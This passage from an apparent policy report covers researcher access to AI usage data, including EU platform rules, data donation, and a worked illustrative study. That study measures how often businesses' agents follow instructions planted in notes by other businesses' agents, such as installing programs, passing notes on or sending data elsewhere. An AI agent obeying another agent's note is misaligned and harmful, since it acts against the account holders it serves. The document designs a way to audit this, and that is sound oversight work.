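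The duty applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot is not obviously either kind of service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, and the Commission began to consider whether to designate it. A designation limited to search might leave other conversations outside the duty, and business agents that use a model through an API fit the law's definition of a platform even less well. The duty would more easily cover a chatbot built into a designated service, such as Grok on the social network X.

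For multi-agent research, Article 40 may be more useful for studying the shared channel than for studying the agents. If agents from different businesses post instructions to one another on a designated platform, the platform has a record of each message, who posted it and when. Researchers could request those records without any AI company's agreement. They would still lack the agents' private instructions and reasoning, and usually any proof that an agent had read a post.

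Other proposals rely on users to donate their own data. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), recommends that AI companies build tools for donating usage data to researchers, report how people use their products, and pilot larger data-sharing programmes. It also asks lawmakers to protect donation, including donation through scraping (automatic copying from a web page). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has used donation to study another kind of AI system, YouTube's recommendation algorithm. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), over 37,000 volunteers installed a browser extension to report videos they wished they had not watched. The algorithm had recommended 71% of the videos they reported. Mozilla then called for laws that require transparency about such systems and protect independent researchers.

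Donors give informed permission, and the company has little chance to select the findings. But donors are not a random sample, and donation, like random sampling, can miss most links between account holders. If 1% of businesses donate their agents' records independently of one another, researchers receive both sides of only 1 exchange in 10,000. Donation would work better if businesses that share a service agreed to donate together.

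### One study from start to finish

Suppose an AI company claims that its customers' agents rarely take instructions from one another, and defines "rarely" as fewer than 1% of cases. Researchers want to test this on a public code-hosting site where many businesses' agents leave and read notes. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

An agent counts as following a passed instruction if it reads a note by another account holder's agent and does what the note asks without a request from its own account holder. An outside panel selects two university researchers. A foundation pays them, and the company pays for computing. The company may redact only what is on an agreed list, and a referee settles disputes within ten working days. The study covers September, which had ended before anyone proposed the study, so nobody could have planted notes to influence the result. The company has set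 the records aside so that it does not delete them when they reach its retention limit.

Before the analysis, the company asks every business whose agents use the site whether the researchers may read some of its episodes, and 60% agree. Asking only the businesses in suspicious episodes would reveal the finding.

| Stage | Who sees what | What survives of the interaction structure | What would stop the study |
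| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | Researchers see artificial episodes and the log format | All five features in form, with invented frequencies | The program finds under 90% of planted cases, or the real logs lack file or owner identifiers |
| Querying full records | The program reads everything; researchers see totals | All five features inside the program, none in the output | The program can match under 70% of notes with their authors |
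| Reading episodes | Researchers see 100 full episodes in a secure environment | All five features, with pseudonyms for owners | Fewer than 30 flagged episodes have permission from both sides, or an attack is still under way |
| Publishing | The public sees noisy counts and approved case descriptions | Only the pattern that the program counted | One business wrote most of the notes that others followed |

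The artificial data contains 2,000 episodes, of which 200 have a planted instruction that an agent follows. Some of the others are near misses, in which an agent reads a note and ignores it, does what the note says before reading it, or belongs to the same business as the note's author. A model labels notes that contain instructions and actions that match them. The researchers' code then checks how the notes and actions are linked, what order they came in, and which business each agent belongs to. The program finds 188 of the 200 planted cases and wrongly flags 9 of the other 1,800 episodes, or 0.5%.

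Company staff review the code and run it on September's records. Agents of 9,000 businesses read at least one note by another business's agent. The program picks one such reading at random for each business and flags 600 of the 9,000. It also reports that it traced 88% of all the notes agents read to the agents that wrote them. People, or agents running on other companies' models, may have written the rest, and the study can't assign those notes to an account holder.

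Each flagged episode involves two businesses, and both must agree before the researchers can read it. If each business has a 60% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, both agree in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, which leaves about 216 of the 600 episodes. This estimate is optimistic if a few businesses wrote many of the notes. If 250 others followed one business's note, that business could keep the researchers from reading all 250 episodes by refusing.

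The researchers draw 50 flagged episodes and 50 unflagged ones from those with permission, and read them in the secure environment. The agents' reasoning, where the company has kept it, helps them tell an agent that obeyed a note from one that had already planned the same step. They judge that the agent followed the note in 35 of the flagged episodes. The other 15 are false alarms, which implies about 180 false alarms among all 600 flagged episodes. The artificial data had suggested about 45, so real agents produce many more near misses than the designers had expected.

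None of the 50 unflagged episodes contains a followed instruction, but the program could still have missed up to about 490 cases among the 8,400 unflagged readings. To lower that limit to about 84, the researchers would have to read 300 unflagged episodes and find no followed instructions.

Before publication, the company adds noise with a total ε of 1, and the unit of privacy is the account holder whose agent read the note. The company uses half of the ε for the number of businesses whose agents read such notes, and half for a table of the flagged episodes by type of instruction. Each business appears in only one row of the table, so each published number is within 6 of the true one 95% of the time.

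| What the note asked for | True count | Published count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install a program | 310 | 313 |
| Change a setting | 170 | 168 |
| Pass the note on | 96 | 97 |
| Send data elsewhere | 24 | 21 |

The public sees only the right-hand column, which adds up to 599, and a published total of 8,998 businesses. The businesses that gave permission also agreed to the release of the exact result from the secure environment, 35 of 50. The estimated share of readings in which an agent followed another business's instruction is therefore

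(599 × 35/50) / 8,998 ≈ 4.7%

Because the researchers read only 50 flagged episodes, the figure could be from about 3.7% to 5.4%. The privacy noise adds almost nothing to this range, so reading more episodes would improve the estimate far more than raising ε would. If the program missed as many cases as is consistent with the unflagged sample, the share could be as high as 10%. Businesses that gave permission may also differ from those that refused. The company can check this by comparing how often the program flagged each group, but the comparison uses more ε.

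Even the lowest of these figures is well above 1%, so the company's claim is false unless the businesses that refused permission are very different from those that gave it. The noise protects those who wrote the notes less well than those who read them, so the researchers would not publish the results if one business wrote most of the notes that others followed. They would report only that they had referred a case to the company's safety staff.

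The researchers also want to describe one episode in which a note passed through four businesses. The company objects that the description reveals a customer's unreleased product. The referee reads both versions and approves the one that omits the product but keeps the four agents, the order in which they read the note and what each did next.
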